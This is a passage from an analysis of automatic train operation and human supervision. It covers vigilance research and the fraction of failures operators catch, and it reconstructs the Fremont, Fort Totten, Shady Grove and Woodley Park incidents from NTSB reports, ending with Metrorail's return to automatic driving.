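Managers can also rely too much on automation. At Southall in west London in 1997, a high-speed train passed two amber signals and a red one and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The high-speed train's warning system and automatic protection were both switched off. Sheridan and colleagues, working largely from press reports, argued that because such systems prevented collisions every day, people had little fear of running a train without them.

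Mode confusion occurs when an operator misunderstands what the automation is doing and therefore what it will do next. In their discussion of trust, Sheridan and colleagues report, without using the term, that airline pilots frequently complain of the problem. The two Metrorail operators who missed the sealed cut-out switch before the Addison Road incident similarly mistook an unprotected train for a protected one. Even an operator with fast reactions may do nothing in this position, because the train seems to be behaving normally.

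Sheridan and colleagues accept that automation can improve the detection of failures when driving would otherwise take all of the operator's attention. Consistent with this, operators in the later MIT study were more aware of bearings, motors and position under full automation. But most of the studies that Sheridan and colleagues reviewed found that people were worse at detecting failures and recovering from them when they were monitoring automation. Freeing the operator's attention probably helps most on a busy station approach and least on a long, quiet stretch of line, where the operator had attention to spare anyway.

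Sheridan and colleagues also warned about sudden changes in workload. An operator may have almost nothing to do for an hour and then have to work out what has gone wrong and correct it at once. They considered this harder in many cases than long periods of steady, heavy work. They noted that in complex tasks the slowest 5 per cent of responses can take 10 or even 100 times as long as the typical one, often because people are confused about what the problem is. In Cogan and colleagues' model of a simple task, the cutoff for the slowest 5 per cent was only about four times the typical response time.

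The paper is a review and reports no new experiments on trains. One of its authors, Harvey, was from the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers, a union whose members had an interest in the paper's recommendation that people keep driving. But its account of vigilance draws on a large body of earlier research and does not depend on that recommendation.

### What newer European work adds

The European study *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* covers the move from GoA1 to GoA2 in two parts. For the part on operators, Mattias Holmgren did a desktop analysis of a Swedish railway, the Iron Ore Line. Holmgren listed the operator's present tasks and used earlier research to predict how automatic driving would change them. Holmgren concluded that the operator would mainly monitor and would be more exposed to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. The analysis did not measure whether operators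 missed failures.

In an experiment for the same study, Julia Lo and colleagues simulated a Dutch line between Hoofddorp and Weesp, with an operator's workstation in one room and a traffic control centre in another. Their main finding was that the controllers' workload increased because the information from automatic operation did not match the controllers' existing software and procedures. This could indirectly affect the operator, because a radio call from a controller may be the only warning of a danger that is out of sight, and a busier controller may take longer to make that call.

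In Britain, TRL's *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* also warns that operators with little to do may miss safety-critical information or fail to act on it. This can happen on manually driven trains too, because some services run slowly or on cautionary signals for long periods.

Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues (2026), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation*, studied takeover requests, in which the system prompts a remote operator to step in. These requests can direct the operator's attention to the problem, but they do not help with unsafe failures that the system has not detected.

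Testing whether operators notice such a failure unprompted would require professionals to supervise automatic driving for a long period before researchers staged a wrong command without warning. In the German experiments, the professionals drove by hand. The MIT experiments used automation but tested mostly students. The Federal Railroad Administration (2017) tested only three professionals in an automated freight-cab simulator.

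### What these data say about the fraction caught

The most direct measurement of *p*, the fraction of failures an operator catches in time, comes from Marinakos and colleagues, whose participants caught 75 per cent. Using this figure in a safety case would cut the rate of uncaught failures to a quarter of the overall failure rate. But the participants had 12 or 20 seconds to respond, knew that faults would occur, and had recently practised the response. With four seconds and no expectation of a fault, they would almost certainly have caught fewer.

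The figures for obstacles depend heavily on the conditions. Alert operators in a simulator eventually reacted to at least 94 per cent of the cubes, assuming any misses were among the missing recordings. But accident data suggest that operators can avoid only about 12 per cent of real collisions. Visibility and stopping distance probably explain much of the difference. If the train cannot stop within the distance the operator can see, *p* is zero however quickly the operator reacts.

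These experiments give no value of *p* for a wrong throttle or braking command. The results for gauges and cubes suggest that *p* would be higher for faults that operators can feel or hear than for faults that look like normal running, but they do not support a figure such as 0.9 or 0.99 for either kind.

Measuring *p* well would take many operators, because an operator who has seen one failure starts looking for the next. To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators catch at least 90 per cent of unexpected failures, researchers would need 29 operators to face one failure each and all catch it. Showing that they catch at least 99 per cent would take 299 operators with no misses. Even then, operators who come to a simulator for an experiment have some reason to expect a failure.

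## What happened when the software gave a wrong command with an operator aboard?

In the accidents at Fremont in 1972 and near Fort Totten in 2009, the equipment commanded too much speed while a person rode in the cab to watch it. Nobody aboard was expecting a failure. The speed command at Fremont was wrong, while the one near Fort Totten would have been right if another train had not been standing on the track.

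### The overrun at Fremont

On 2 October 1972, a train on San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) failed to stop at the Fremont terminus. Friedlander (1975) reports in *Fixing BART* that a crystal oscillator in the automatic operation equipment had transmitted the wrong speed command, and that the train ploughed into a sandpile installed to catch overruns.

A crystal oscillator produces an electrical signal at a steady frequency, like the crystal in a quartz watch. A well-designed train brakes if the oscillator stops, because it receives no command. If the oscillator instead runs at the wrong frequency, equipment that depends on it may produce a different but valid command, which the train will follow.

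The operator, whom BART called an attendant, should have had good cues, because a train that approaches a terminal too fast feels wrong to anyone who makes the trip every day. The difficulty is having enough time to react. In the earlier example of a train that speeds up from 25 mph when it should be braking for a station, the operator had about a second and a half to press the emergency brake. With 50 metres of spare track beyond the stopping mark, the operator would have just under four seconds. These speeds and braking rates are illustrative, but they suggest that the length of spare track can matter as much as the operator's alertness.

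A fault in the operation equipment should not have been able to cause the overrun, because the protection layer is supposed to overrule that equipment. One possible explanation is that the overspeed detectors, which compare a train's actual speed with its commanded speed, also received the false command and so detected no overspeed. BART's expert panel proposed a backup for the protection system, which fits this explanation.

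Friedlander's *Bigger bugs in Bart?* describes two later investigations that found other problems. In one, investigators judged the system not completely safe. In the other, the research organisation Battelle identified potentially unsafe conditions if several train-detection circuits failed at once.

The NTSB's *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* (1973) made the more radical recommendation that transit agencies replace the fail-safe concept with an organised programme of safety engineering and management. The recommendation makes more sense if "fail-safe" means trusting each part to fail in the way its designers intended, because the oscillator failed in a different way.

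In a May 1976 survey, four years after Fremont, the Office of Technology Assessment still described the human role in automatic train control as monitoring the equipment and acting as "the ultimate safety backup". Washington's Metrorail had opened two months earlier.

### How a train disappeared near Fort Totten

During the afternoon rush hour on 22 June 2009, a six-car Metrorail train heading towards Fort Totten station stopped on a curve just over half a mile away. The six-car train behind ran into it at about 49 mph. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the accident to a 738-foot track circuit that had stopped detecting trains.

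Metrorail's track circuits used a coded audio-frequency signal instead of a steady current. A transmitter sent the signal into the rails at one end of the block, and a receiver at the other end kept a relay energized as long as the signal was strong enough and had the right code.

The transmitter's amplifier also produced an unwanted oscillation, which leaked into the receiver through the metal equipment rack. The oscillation pulsed in time with the real signal, so the receiver accepted it as valid. The relay could stay up even while a train's wheels were diverting the signal in the rails.

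The fault became dangerous on 17 June, when a crew replaced the part that connected the transmitter to the rails. They had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to get the relay to work. In the NTSB's later tests, the oscillation prevented train detection at 55 per cent but not at 30 or 60. A slightly higher or lower setting might have hidden the fault.

From then on the circuit failed to detect nearly every train. At Metrorail's normal frequencies, more than a thousand trains must have crossed it in the five days before the accident. Metrorail sent speed commands only to trains it had detected, so an undetected train received none and began to brake. It usually coasted into the next circuit, which detected it and sent it speed commands again. Operators would have seen the command drop briefly to zero, which often happened in traffic, and the NTSB found no record that any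 of them had reported it.

The train that was struck was going too slowly to coast through the faulty circuit. Its operator was driving by hand, against Metrorail's rules, and entered the circuit at about 25 mph after receiving a command that allowed 45. The NTSB noted that congestion could have slowed an automatically driven train just as much. The train stopped with its rear about 50 feet inside the circuit. If it had stopped a car's length earlier, its last wheels would have been on the previous circuit, which passed its tests after the accident, and the train behind would probably have stayed where it was.

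Stopping a train that receives no command is the correct closed-loop response. Here it left the train standing where the equipment could not detect it.

### The last minute and a half

The table shows the movements of the train behind, which was running in automatic mode. That train had no event recorder, so the NTSB reconstructed its positions from track-circuit records. Times marked "about" are estimates based on those positions.

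| Time | Event | What the operator could perceive |
|---|---|---|
| 4:56:41 | The speed command falls from 55 mph to 0 | Normal braking for traffic ahead |
| 4:57:03 | The train stops | Nothing unusual |
| 4:57:19 | The train ahead is standing undetected in the faulty circuit | Nothing; it is out of sight |
| 4:57:20 | The command rises from 0 to 55 mph | The train moves off as if the line had cleared |
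| 4:57:39 | The train is 1,830 feet from the stopped train, at about 43 mph | Still nothing |
| About 4:57:48 | The gap is 1,180 feet | Part of the stopped train's rear |
| About 4:57:57 | The gap is 470 feet | The whole rear, with both red marker lights |
| 4:58:08 | The third rail loses power | |

When the train stopped, the operator told passengers that there was another train ahead. The operator could not have seen it from there, and was probably assuming from experience that the software had stopped the train for traffic. When the command returned, it was natural to assume that the traffic had moved.

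The time of the collision is the least certain in the sequence. The estimate is about 4:58:03, five seconds before the power failed. The NTSB could not establish the exact moment, but an early time best matched the damage to the cars.

### How late could the operator have braked?

The NTSB calculated that the trains would still have collided at about 24 mph if the operator had applied the emergency brake as soon as the whole rear of the stopped train was visible, and at about 44 mph if the operator had applied it three seconds later.

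These figures are enough to estimate the train's stopping distance. Let *v* be its speed in feet per second and *a* its deceleration. Since 24 mph is 35.2 feet per second, immediate braking gives:

*v*² − 2*a* × 470 = 35.2²

In the delayed case the train first covers 3*v* feet without braking, and 44 mph is 64.5 feet per second:

*v*² − 2*a*(470 − 3*v*) = 64.5²

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *av* ≈ 487. The speed is then about 56 mph and the deceleration about 5.9 ft/s², or 1.8 m/s². At that speed and deceleration, a train needs about 575 feet to stop.

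This is an estimate, because the calculation uses one constant braking rate, whereas the NTSB used Metrorail's table of emergency braking rates, adjusted for the slope. The result is still fairly robust. The speed is close to the 55 mph command, and allowing a second for the brakes to build up changes the speed to 53 mph and the deceleration to 6.2 ft/s² but only reduces the total stopping distance to 570 feet. The result also fits the NTSB's train positions, which imply an average of about 48 mph between 4:57:39 and 4:57:46, with the train still gaining speed.

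The next table gives the time margin at each point. A negative margin means that it was already too late.

| Braking begins | Distance left | Time margin | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first partial view | 1,180 feet | 7.3 seconds | No collision |
| At the last effective moment | 575 feet | 0 | No collision |
| At full view | 470 feet | −1.3 seconds | 24 mph |
| Three seconds after full view | About 220 feet | −4.3 seconds | 44 mph |
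| When the operator probably braked | About 140 feet | −5.3 seconds | 49 mph |

The last row is derived from the impact speed of 49 mph, which the NTSB calculated from the damage. It suggests that the operator braked about four seconds after the stopped train came into full view. If the impact speed is off by up to 3 mph either way, the delay could be anywhere from about 3.4 to 4.7 seconds. The NTSB said it could not determine the operator's reaction time.

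A four-second reaction is not slow. In the German simulator experiments, about one in ten reactions to the largest bright cube would have taken longer, even though those operators only had to sound a horn.

Even a late override could have made the collision much less severe. At 24 mph the train would have had about a quarter of the energy it had at 49. Metrorail's chief vehicle engineer later estimated that the body of this older type of car could fail in a collision at 12 to 15 mph, though probably without serious loss of interior space. To keep the impact below 15 mph, the operator would have had to brake within about half a second after the last effective moment. In the actual collision, the front car lost 63 feet of survival space, about 84 per cent of its length.

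### Was the operator at fault?

The NTSB did not blame the operator, concluding that there was not enough time to stop once the other train came into full view. It found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol or illegal drugs, and phone records showed no activity while the operator was responsible for the train. It also cited research showing that people tend to miss failures in automation that has been very reliable. The operator had finished training only four months earlier, but had regularly worked rush-hour trains and had probably seen the software stop for traffic many times.

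The conclusion about time is correct but narrow, because it counts only from when the stopped train was in full view. An override would still have worked for about seven seconds after part of the train became visible. It is harder to judge whether the operator could reasonably have used those seconds.

The train's ordinary braking rate can be estimated from its earlier stop, when it covered the last 279 feet in 13 seconds, which implies a deceleration of about 3.3 ft/s². At that rate, it would need roughly 1,000 feet to stop from 55 mph. An operator who first saw the stopped train at 1,180 feet would have had no reason to suspect the software for about two seconds, because the operator's own train could still have stopped normally. After that, the absence of braking was evidence of a fault, and the operator then had about five seconds before even the emergency brake would be too late.

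Throughout those five seconds, the operator could see only part of the other train. The line curved to the right there, and fencing separated the metro from freight tracks on either side. With four parallel tracks, a partial view might not have shown which track the train was on or whether it was moving. The operator of the struck train looked out just after the impact and at first thought a freight train from the next track was involved.

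An exceptionally suspicious operator might have stopped in time, but a railway could not count on having one. This was especially so because an operator who braked hard for every partly visible train in rush hour would make many unnecessary stops.

### Two operators who did stop in time

Metrorail had seen the same kind of failure four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, a controller sent a train the wrong way beyond Rosslyn station, and traffic backed up in the tunnel behind it. One train stopped in a track circuit that failed to detect it, so the train behind continued to receive speed commands.

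That train's operator saw the other train and realised that the automatic system was not slowing their own. The operator pressed the button that stops automatic operation, which applies the brakes without an emergency stop, and estimated that the train stopped 50 feet short of the one ahead. Once traffic was moving again, this train pulled forward into the same track circuit, and the control system stopped detecting it too. The operator of the next train used the emergency brake and stopped an estimated 20 feet short of it.

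The human backstop clearly worked in both cases. Both operators were running their trains automatically, and neither had any warning that the circuit had failed. Together with the Fort Totten collision, these cases suggest that operators caught two out of three such failures, but with so few incidents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 9 to 99 per cent. Any unreported near-collisions would also change the figure.

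The overrides protected the two trains but did not immediately reveal the fault. The first operator reported what seemed to be a problem with speed commands, and the next train still encountered the same fault. About an hour and a half later, an engineer working on a different failure overheard someone mention the emergency braking and asked for the data. Engineers then found that the circuit was failing to detect trains, and required staff to confirm that each train had left that stretch before letting in another.

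They replaced every component of the circuit but never established the cause. When the NTSB had the old modules tested in 2009, they showed the same kind of oscillation as the modules at Fort Totten. Stored data showed that the circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least October 1988.

### How the fault got past the closed-loop principle

The Metrorail system was designed on the closed-loop principle, which the NTSB quotes in its report. The signals would have turned restrictive if the receiver had stopped receiving a signal. But the receiver checked only the strength and code of the signal it received, and could not check whether that signal had come through the rails. The fault at Fremont also produced a false command instead of no command.

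The transmitter and receiver were supposed to monitor the rails between them, but they shared a rack and a power source, so a false signal could pass from one to the other without going through the rails. The NTSB found another possible source of false signals in corrugated rail, where sparks between the wheels and the ripples in the rail can imitate the track-circuit signal. Metrorail's engineers considered these false signals harmless because they stopped when the train did. The NTSB wanted a full safety analysis of anything that could make a train undetectable.

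Another weakness was that the system calculated speed commands only from the track circuits' current state, so it could not recognize when a train had disappeared from detection in one block without appearing in the next. Requiring evidence that the train had left the block, as well as evidence that the block was empty, would have exposed the contradiction.

Safety analysis should have found some of this. The NTSB had urged a systematic hazard analysis of Metrorail in 1970, while the system was still being planned. In 1980, consultants drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could lead to a collision, but they left out failures of the train-control components.

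Testing was the last chance to catch a faulty track circuit. Technicians check a circuit by connecting the rails with a small resistance that imitates a train's wheels. After the Rosslyn incident, Metrorail found that a faulty circuit could pass this test at both ends but fail it in the middle. It issued a bulletin requiring a test in the middle, but none of the six train-control employees whom investigators interviewed in 2009 knew about it.

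The crew leader who worked on the Fort Totten circuit said her crew had tested it in three places and it had passed. The NTSB doubted that one of those places was the middle, where the circuit consistently failed in later tests. She also said the circuit had correctly detected the first passenger train that morning, but the recorded data showed otherwise.

The crew did notice that the circuit was "bobbing", or switching between occupied and vacant with no train present. They replaced a card, watched two trains pass, reported the problem and went off duty. Metrorail opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the accident. The crew's supervisor told investigators that technicians should shut down a faulty circuit, but that "the mentality now is move trains".

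A nearby circuit on the opposite track had also repeatedly failed to detect trains since December 2007. Technicians adjusted it and replaced parts several times, but the failures continued until Metrorail replaced its modules in August 2009. The earlier safety-case example assumed one unsafe failure per million operating hours, but these two circuits often failed to detect trains. Collisions were rare mainly because trains seldom stopped entirely inside the faulty block.

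### Why the control room did not notice

Controllers in central Washington could watch the trains on screens, but their displays relied on the same track circuits. At 4:57:19 the screen showed the stopped train as a single white block, meaning that a circuit that should have been occupied indicated vacant. The block was in the wrong place, because the circuit where the train stood appeared normal and empty. By 4:57:39 the train had disappeared from the screen. The display then placed the approaching train's label two blocks ahead of its real position.

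The software had removed the stopped train by design. Faulty circuits regularly created "ghost" trains, so the software deleted any train, without an alarm, if every sign of it disappeared for 30 seconds. It deleted more than 1,000 ghosts a week and could not distinguish them from a real train that the circuits had lost.

The faulty circuit had also set off alarms throughout the previous five days. But across the network, controllers received about 5,000 alarms a week for circuits that falsely appeared occupied and 3,000 for circuits that falsely appeared vacant, which together averaged one every 76 seconds. About 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits caused most of these alarms. Metrorail classed them as minor, and the computer acknowledged and deleted any that a controller ignored for 60 seconds.

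The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger or warn either operator. Controllers could not have changed the false speed command themselves, because equipment beside the track generated it, so they would have had to radio the operator.

Metrorail had a better tool, software its engineers wrote after Rosslyn. It searched the stored data for circuits that became vacant within three seconds of a train's entering the next one, too soon for even a four-car train to have left. The engineers recommended running it monthly. Managers said staff had run it monthly or even weekly, but a superintendent found no records of this. Even a reliable monthly check would have had only about a one-in-six chance of falling within the five days before the collision.

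### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB named two probable causes, the failed track-circuit modules and Metrorail's failure to adopt the improved test as standard across the system. It also criticised the agency's safety culture and the weak oversight of the agency. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to Metrorail's general manager, contains 15 recommendations. They include removing all modules of the type that failed, testing the remaining modules regularly, analysing every foreseeable way the system could lose track of a train, and making sure technicians understand safety bulletins and act on them. None is to train operators to watch more closely or brake sooner.

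By then Metrorail had tested its track circuits and found the same kind of oscillation in 82 of them, eight of which needed correcting. According to the letter, Metrorail was also adding a warning to its test procedure telling technicians not to pass a bobbing circuit until they had found and fixed the cause.

Three weeks after the accident, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation that Metrorail analyse its track-circuit data in real time and raise an alert whenever a train disappeared from the data. An alert at 4:57:20 would have left about 35 seconds to radio the operator before it was too late to stop with the emergency brake. By sight alone, the operator had about five seconds to notice evidence of a fault and brake in time. But controllers would have had to pick out that alert from thousands of false ones, so Metrorail first tried to reduce the number of false alarms.

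## Is the operator allowed to override, and does manual driving make things safer?

Thirteen years before the Fort Totten collision, another Metrorail train hit a standing train while under automatic control. The operator had more than a minute to intervene, noticed something unusual and reported it by radio, but the control centre said to stay in automatic mode.

### The collision at Shady Grove

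Snow began falling on Washington at about 9:10 p.m. on 6 January 1996. After 10 p.m., trains on the above-ground part of the Red Line started sliding past their platforms. One of them, a four-car train with two passengers, ran about 470 feet beyond the platform at Shady Grove, the end of the line, and hit an empty standby train at 22 to 29 mph. The collision killed the operator, but the passengers were unhurt.

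The table follows the account in the NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996).

| Time | What the train did | What the operator and controller did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | The train ahead overran Twinbrook by one car | The controller told its operator to stay in automatic |
| 10:27 | The accident train overran Twinbrook by all four cars | The controller told the operator to go on to the next station in automatic |
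| 10:31 | It overran Rockville by one car | The controller had the operator open the doors of the other three cars |
| 10:35 | It left Rockville with a speed command of 75 mph | The operator reported the command; the controller said the overrun had caused it, and to stay in automatic |
| 10:36 | It reached 75 mph | The operator reported this, and the controller acknowledged it |
| 10:37 | It was about 1,140 feet from the platform, still above 50 mph | The controller asked whether the speed had dropped; the operator answered that it was "down to 35/35" |

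That last answer was misleading. The console showed the protection system's limit, the supervision system's limit and the train's actual speed. The operator had read out all three when the train reached 75 mph, but "35/35" was probably only the two limits. The controller concluded that the train was slowing for the station as it should. The controller later told investigators that there had seemed to be no emergency to justify overruling the system, and that doing so would have "put my job on the line".

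### Why the train could not stop

Metrorail normally kept trains to 59 mph or less by sending them a lower limit from the supervision system at each station. Because the front of the train had stopped beyond the Rockville platform, it could not receive this limit and defaulted to the highest speed that the train protection system allowed, which is the opposite of what the closed-loop principle requires. The supervision system was never built to meet that principle, and the NTSB criticised Metrorail for relying on it for safety.

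Protection should still have stopped the train in time, since 75 mph was within its limits. But Metrorail had laid out its track circuits assuming trains would slow by at least 1.65 mph per second. The specification for the equipment that keeps wheels from sliding required only 0.88 mph per second on very slippery rails, and the NTSB calculated that the accident train managed about 1.1. The control system could not check whether a train was achieving the commanded braking rate.

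The next table shows the resulting stopping distances, assuming steady braking. Automatic braking began 2,822 feet before the stopping mark and 3,422 feet before the standby train.

| Speed when braking starts | Stopping distance at 1.65 mph per second | Stopping distance at 1.1 mph per second |
|---|---|---|
| 75 mph | 2,500 feet | 3,750 feet |
| 59 mph | 1,550 feet | 2,320 feet |
| 49 mph | 1,070 feet | 1,600 feet |

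At the assumed braking rate, the train would have stopped at the platform from 75 mph. At the actual rate, it was bound to hit the standby train from that speed, but it would have stopped at the platform from 59 mph. The NTSB's tests on wetted rails gave similar results, with stops from 75 mph taking between 3,353 and 4,588 feet.

The NTSB found no fault in the signals or in the train's brakes, so no inspection of the equipment that evening would have revealed the danger. The repeated overruns were the best available evidence of it, and the operators and controllers knew about them.

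### Why the control centre refused manual driving

For most of Metrorail's first 20 years, operators drove by hand in bad weather, with protection still on, and entered stations at no more than 25 mph. At the braking rate of the Shady Grove train, a train going 25 mph stops in about 420 feet, and the platform there is 600 feet long, so the rule had hidden the error in the braking assumption. Operators also drove by hand on the first trip of the morning, in case a hazard had appeared on the track overnight, and for part of one day a week to stay in practice.

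Metrorail ended routine manual driving in November 1995. Trains had developed an unusual number of wheel flats, which form when a locked wheel slides along the rail, and a team of vehicle engineers blamed manual braking. The director of engineering wanted more tests before accepting that explanation, but on 17 November Metrorail issued a notice ordering controllers never to permit manual driving except in an emergency, without defining an emergency.

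Station overruns rose at once. Metrorail recorded 14 in the first 17 days of the month and 49 in the remaining 13, although less rain and snow fell in the second period. It recorded another 85 in December. The NTSB accepted that other factors may have contributed, but criticised managers for not investigating.

Its criticism of the policy's effect on wheel flats is less convincing. The NTSB reported 82 flats in the six weeks before the change and 92 in the six weeks after. These totals leave out the week of the change, which had 76 flats, most of them from the days before the notice. With that week included, the six-week total before the change is 150. The ban may have reduced wheel flats, or they may have fallen because the November storm passed.

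On the night of the accident, one controller asked several times for permission to let operators drive by hand, and said the superintendent refused each time. The superintendent did not recall the requests but said the answer would have been no.

Staff did not agree on the maximum speed. A board in the control room listed it as 59 mph, and the instructor who trained the operator said the right response to a command for a higher speed was to stop the train and call the control centre. The superintendent had asked what to do about a train running at 75 mph and was told to let it continue. After the accident, the deputy general manager said that 75 mph was a sign of trouble even in dry weather.

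### Knowledge, time and permission

To override the software successfully, an operator has to know that the train is in danger, have time to act and have permission. Simulator experiments mostly measure the time, but the operator at Shady Grove had plenty of time.

The operator first reported the 75 mph command more than a minute before automatic braking began. Slowing at 1.1 mph per second, the train would have stopped just short of the standby train if the brakes had come on three seconds earlier, and at the platform if they had come on about eight seconds earlier.

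The train had already slid past two platforms and was going unusually fast, but the operator had held the job for only two months. According to the NTSB, the operator had probably never driven above about 60 mph, and almost certainly never in such weather. Neither the operator nor anyone in the control room knew that the braking assumption was wrong.

Metrorail's rule 3.1 gave operators final responsibility for their passengers and required them to stop if anyone, of any rank, gave an instruction that would endanger those passengers. In practice, though, the operator could slow the train only by stopping automatic operation or using the emergency brake, and doing either would have meant disobeying the control centre. The operator also could not have known that controllers had been ordered to refuse manual driving.

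If an inexperienced operator reports an odd speed and is calmly told to carry on, the instruction is also evidence to the operator that the speed is normal. The NTSB thought the reply may have given the operator a false sense of security. It concluded that the operator had acted as someone with limited experience would, and blamed the accident on Metrorail's management.

A month later, Metrorail restated rule 3.1 and added a requirement that operators check at every platform in bad weather that the supervision system's limit was 49 mph or less. If it was higher, they had to call the control centre, and stop the train if they could not get through. Controllers then had to have the train stopped and driven by hand to the next station. The new check was more useful than the restated rule because operators only had to compare a number on the console with 49, rather than judge whether 75 mph was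 dangerous on icy rails.

The NTSB recommended similarly clear rules for controllers on when to stop a train. It also wanted operators to stay proficient in manual driving and told Metrorail to correct the mismatch between its braking and its track circuits.

### A train that rolled backwards in manual mode

The NTSB's Shady Grove report acknowledged evidence that human operators had caused most of Metrorail's accidents and incidents since the system opened, so the accident does not by itself show that Metrorail should have let operators drive manually. The NTSB's next major investigation at Metrorail concerned a train under manual control.

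On 3 November 2004, an operator was taking an empty six-car train uphill from Woodley Park station. Metrorail required manual mode for empty trains. The train stopped on the slope, then rolled back about 2,246 feet in 78 seconds and hit a train at the station platform at about 36 mph. Ambulances took about 20 people to hospital. The operator of the standing train had seen the other train coming and told passengers to get off.

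In automatic mode, every Metrorail car had rollback protection, which stops a train that starts to move backwards. In manual mode, only 70 recently rebuilt cars had it, and none of them were in this train. When investigators let a train of rebuilt cars roll back on the same slope, the protection stopped it within six to eight seconds, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Trains* (2006).

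The operator had the time and permission to brake. The rules required operators to use the emergency brake whenever a train had to stop to avoid a collision. Even the ordinary brake would probably have prevented the collision if applied at least seven or eight seconds before impact, assuming it could slow the train by 3 mph per second on level track.

The operator claimed to have tried both the brakes and the motors. The NTSB found that the brakes worked and that the train had gained speed just as test trains did when nobody braked. It concluded that the operator, who had had at most about five hours of uninterrupted sleep the night before, had probably not noticed that the train was moving.

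This trip demanded very little of the operator, although people often expect manual driving to keep an operator alert. The train carried no passengers and made no station stops, and the cab was quiet. Investigators who rolled back in a similar train felt almost no motion, and the tunnel lights were the best clue that they were moving.

Metrorail's managers, instructors and operators also mistakenly believed that all the trains had rollback protection in both modes. Instructors therefore never taught operators, who had to stop a rollback when the equipment did not, that applying power works only below about 2 mph and that they must brake above that speed.

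### What happened when people drove every train

Station overruns continued during the 15 years of manual driving that followed the Fort Totten collision. The safety commission counted 144 in 2023 and 155 by 1 October 2024 (WMSC, *Automatic Train Control Violations*, 2024). The daily rate was about 43 per cent higher in 2024, but without the number of stops in each year, it is unclear whether operators had become less accurate or trains were making more stops.

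Red-signal overruns, in which a train passes a stop signal without permission, are potentially much more dangerous. They rose from 9 in 2023 to 14 in 2024. WMSC's *Red Signal Overruns* (2025) examined all 42 since January 2021 and found that automatic driving could have prevented 6. Another 23 happened in rail yards or involved maintenance vehicles, and Metrorail does not use automatic operation for either. The remaining 13 were on the main line but in situations that automatic operation does not support, such as when trains in both directions share one track.

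Automatic driving could therefore have prevented about a third of the main-line cases but only a seventh of all cases. Most of the risk came from movements that people would have to make by hand anyway.

One of the 42 shows that an operator can notice an unsafe failure and still not act on it. On 6 June 2024, technicians near King Street station were testing the equipment that sends speed commands. They had set it up wrongly, and a passenger train received a 55 mph command at a red signal. The operator passed the signal, then reported that it had been red but the train had speed commands.

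This operator was driving by hand and had independent evidence of danger, a red light, but apparently gave more weight to the command in the cab. Automatic driving would not have helped, because the software would have followed the same command. The controller then gave permission to continue to the station, and the operator drove through the junction without checking which way the rails were set, damaging a switch.

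An incident in March 2023 comes closer to testing supervision. An operator on the Silver Line switched to automatic mode out of curiosity, although Metrorail had banned it. At Innovation Center the train failed to detect the signal for its programmed stop and ran a car and a half past the platform. The operator noticed that the signal had dropped out but, by their own account, did not react quickly enough. Cab video from the trip showed the operator eating. The operator admitted using automatic mode several times before, on one trip "to rest my hands".

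This operator knew about the failure and had permission to brake, but ran out of time. The case is weak evidence about properly trained supervisors, because the operator was breaking the rules and Metrorail had not yet certified the stopping equipment.

### The return to automatic operation

The commission agreed to automatic operation on the Red Line on 9 December 2024, and trains began using it that month. By the commission's meeting on 28 January, trains on the line had overrun stations 133 times, 119 of them in automatic mode. The total was about 220 by early April, according to WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*. The commission's director of systems engineering said the system "cannot be relied upon" to stop trains at fixed locations.

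The table gives a rate only where the number of stops is known. The 1995 rate uses Metrorail's estimate of 20,000 to 25,000 stops a day, and the Red Line rate comes from WMATA's figure that 99.97 per cent of stops were accurate.

| Period | Main way of driving | Overruns | Overruns per 100,000 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995, all lines | Automatic | 399 | 4 to 5.5 |
| 2023, all lines | Manual | 144 | Unknown |
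| January to September 2024, all lines | Manual | 155 | Unknown |
| December 2024 to early April 2025, Red Line | Automatic | About 200 in automatic mode | About 30 |

The Red Line's rate under automatic operation was at least five times the system's 1995 rate, but the definitions differ. The 1995 count included only trains with at least one set of doors off the platform, while in 2025 the commission counted any stop beyond the mark for an eight-car train.

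Automatic operation almost certainly made overruns more frequent on the Red Line at first, although the 2023 rate is unknown. Even if all 144 overruns in 2023 had been on the Red Line, the line would have averaged 12 a month, compared with nearly 60 in the first months of automatic operation. The number of stops would have had to grow almost fivefold to explain the difference.

Overruns fell during the winter, from about three a day before the January meeting to a little over one a day afterwards. This may explain why FOX 5's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns* reports 216 overruns but gives a pace of 350 a year. If evenly spread, the 216 overruns would imply nearly 700 a year, but 350 is not far from the later pace.

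Metrorail suspected that operators were causing some of the overruns by intervening. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) names two buttons. One cancels a station stop, so pressing it by mistake can send the train through the station. The other stops automatic operation and applies the brakes. The report does not explain how braking could cause an overrun, but pressing the button presumably ends the planned braking curve and leaves the operator to finish the stop.

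From 31 December, Metrorail told operators not to press the cancel button at all. They were to press the stop button only if the train lost the signal for its programmed stop or was going faster than 20 mph at a marker labelled 150 feet. If that marker is 150 feet before the stopping point, a train passing it at 20 mph must slow by about 2 mph per second to stop on the mark. If full service braking slows the train by 3 mph per second, the operator would have just under two seconds to react.

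Like the 49 mph check that followed Shady Grove, this rule has the operator compare one speed with one limit at one place. But it also tells operators not to override the software in any other case, even when they might feel that the train is coming in too fast. That is reasonable for station stops, where protection still keeps trains apart and needless interventions were apparently doing harm, but it would be a bad rule for obstacles on the track.

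Equipment was probably to blame as well. Before it would approve automatic operation on the Green and Yellow lines, the commission asked for a schedule for updating the software and adjusting the antennas on Metrorail's 7000-series cars. It also asked how and when Metrorail would disable the cancel button, and required extra protection for track workers within 800 feet of the stopping mark, whom an overrun could endanger.

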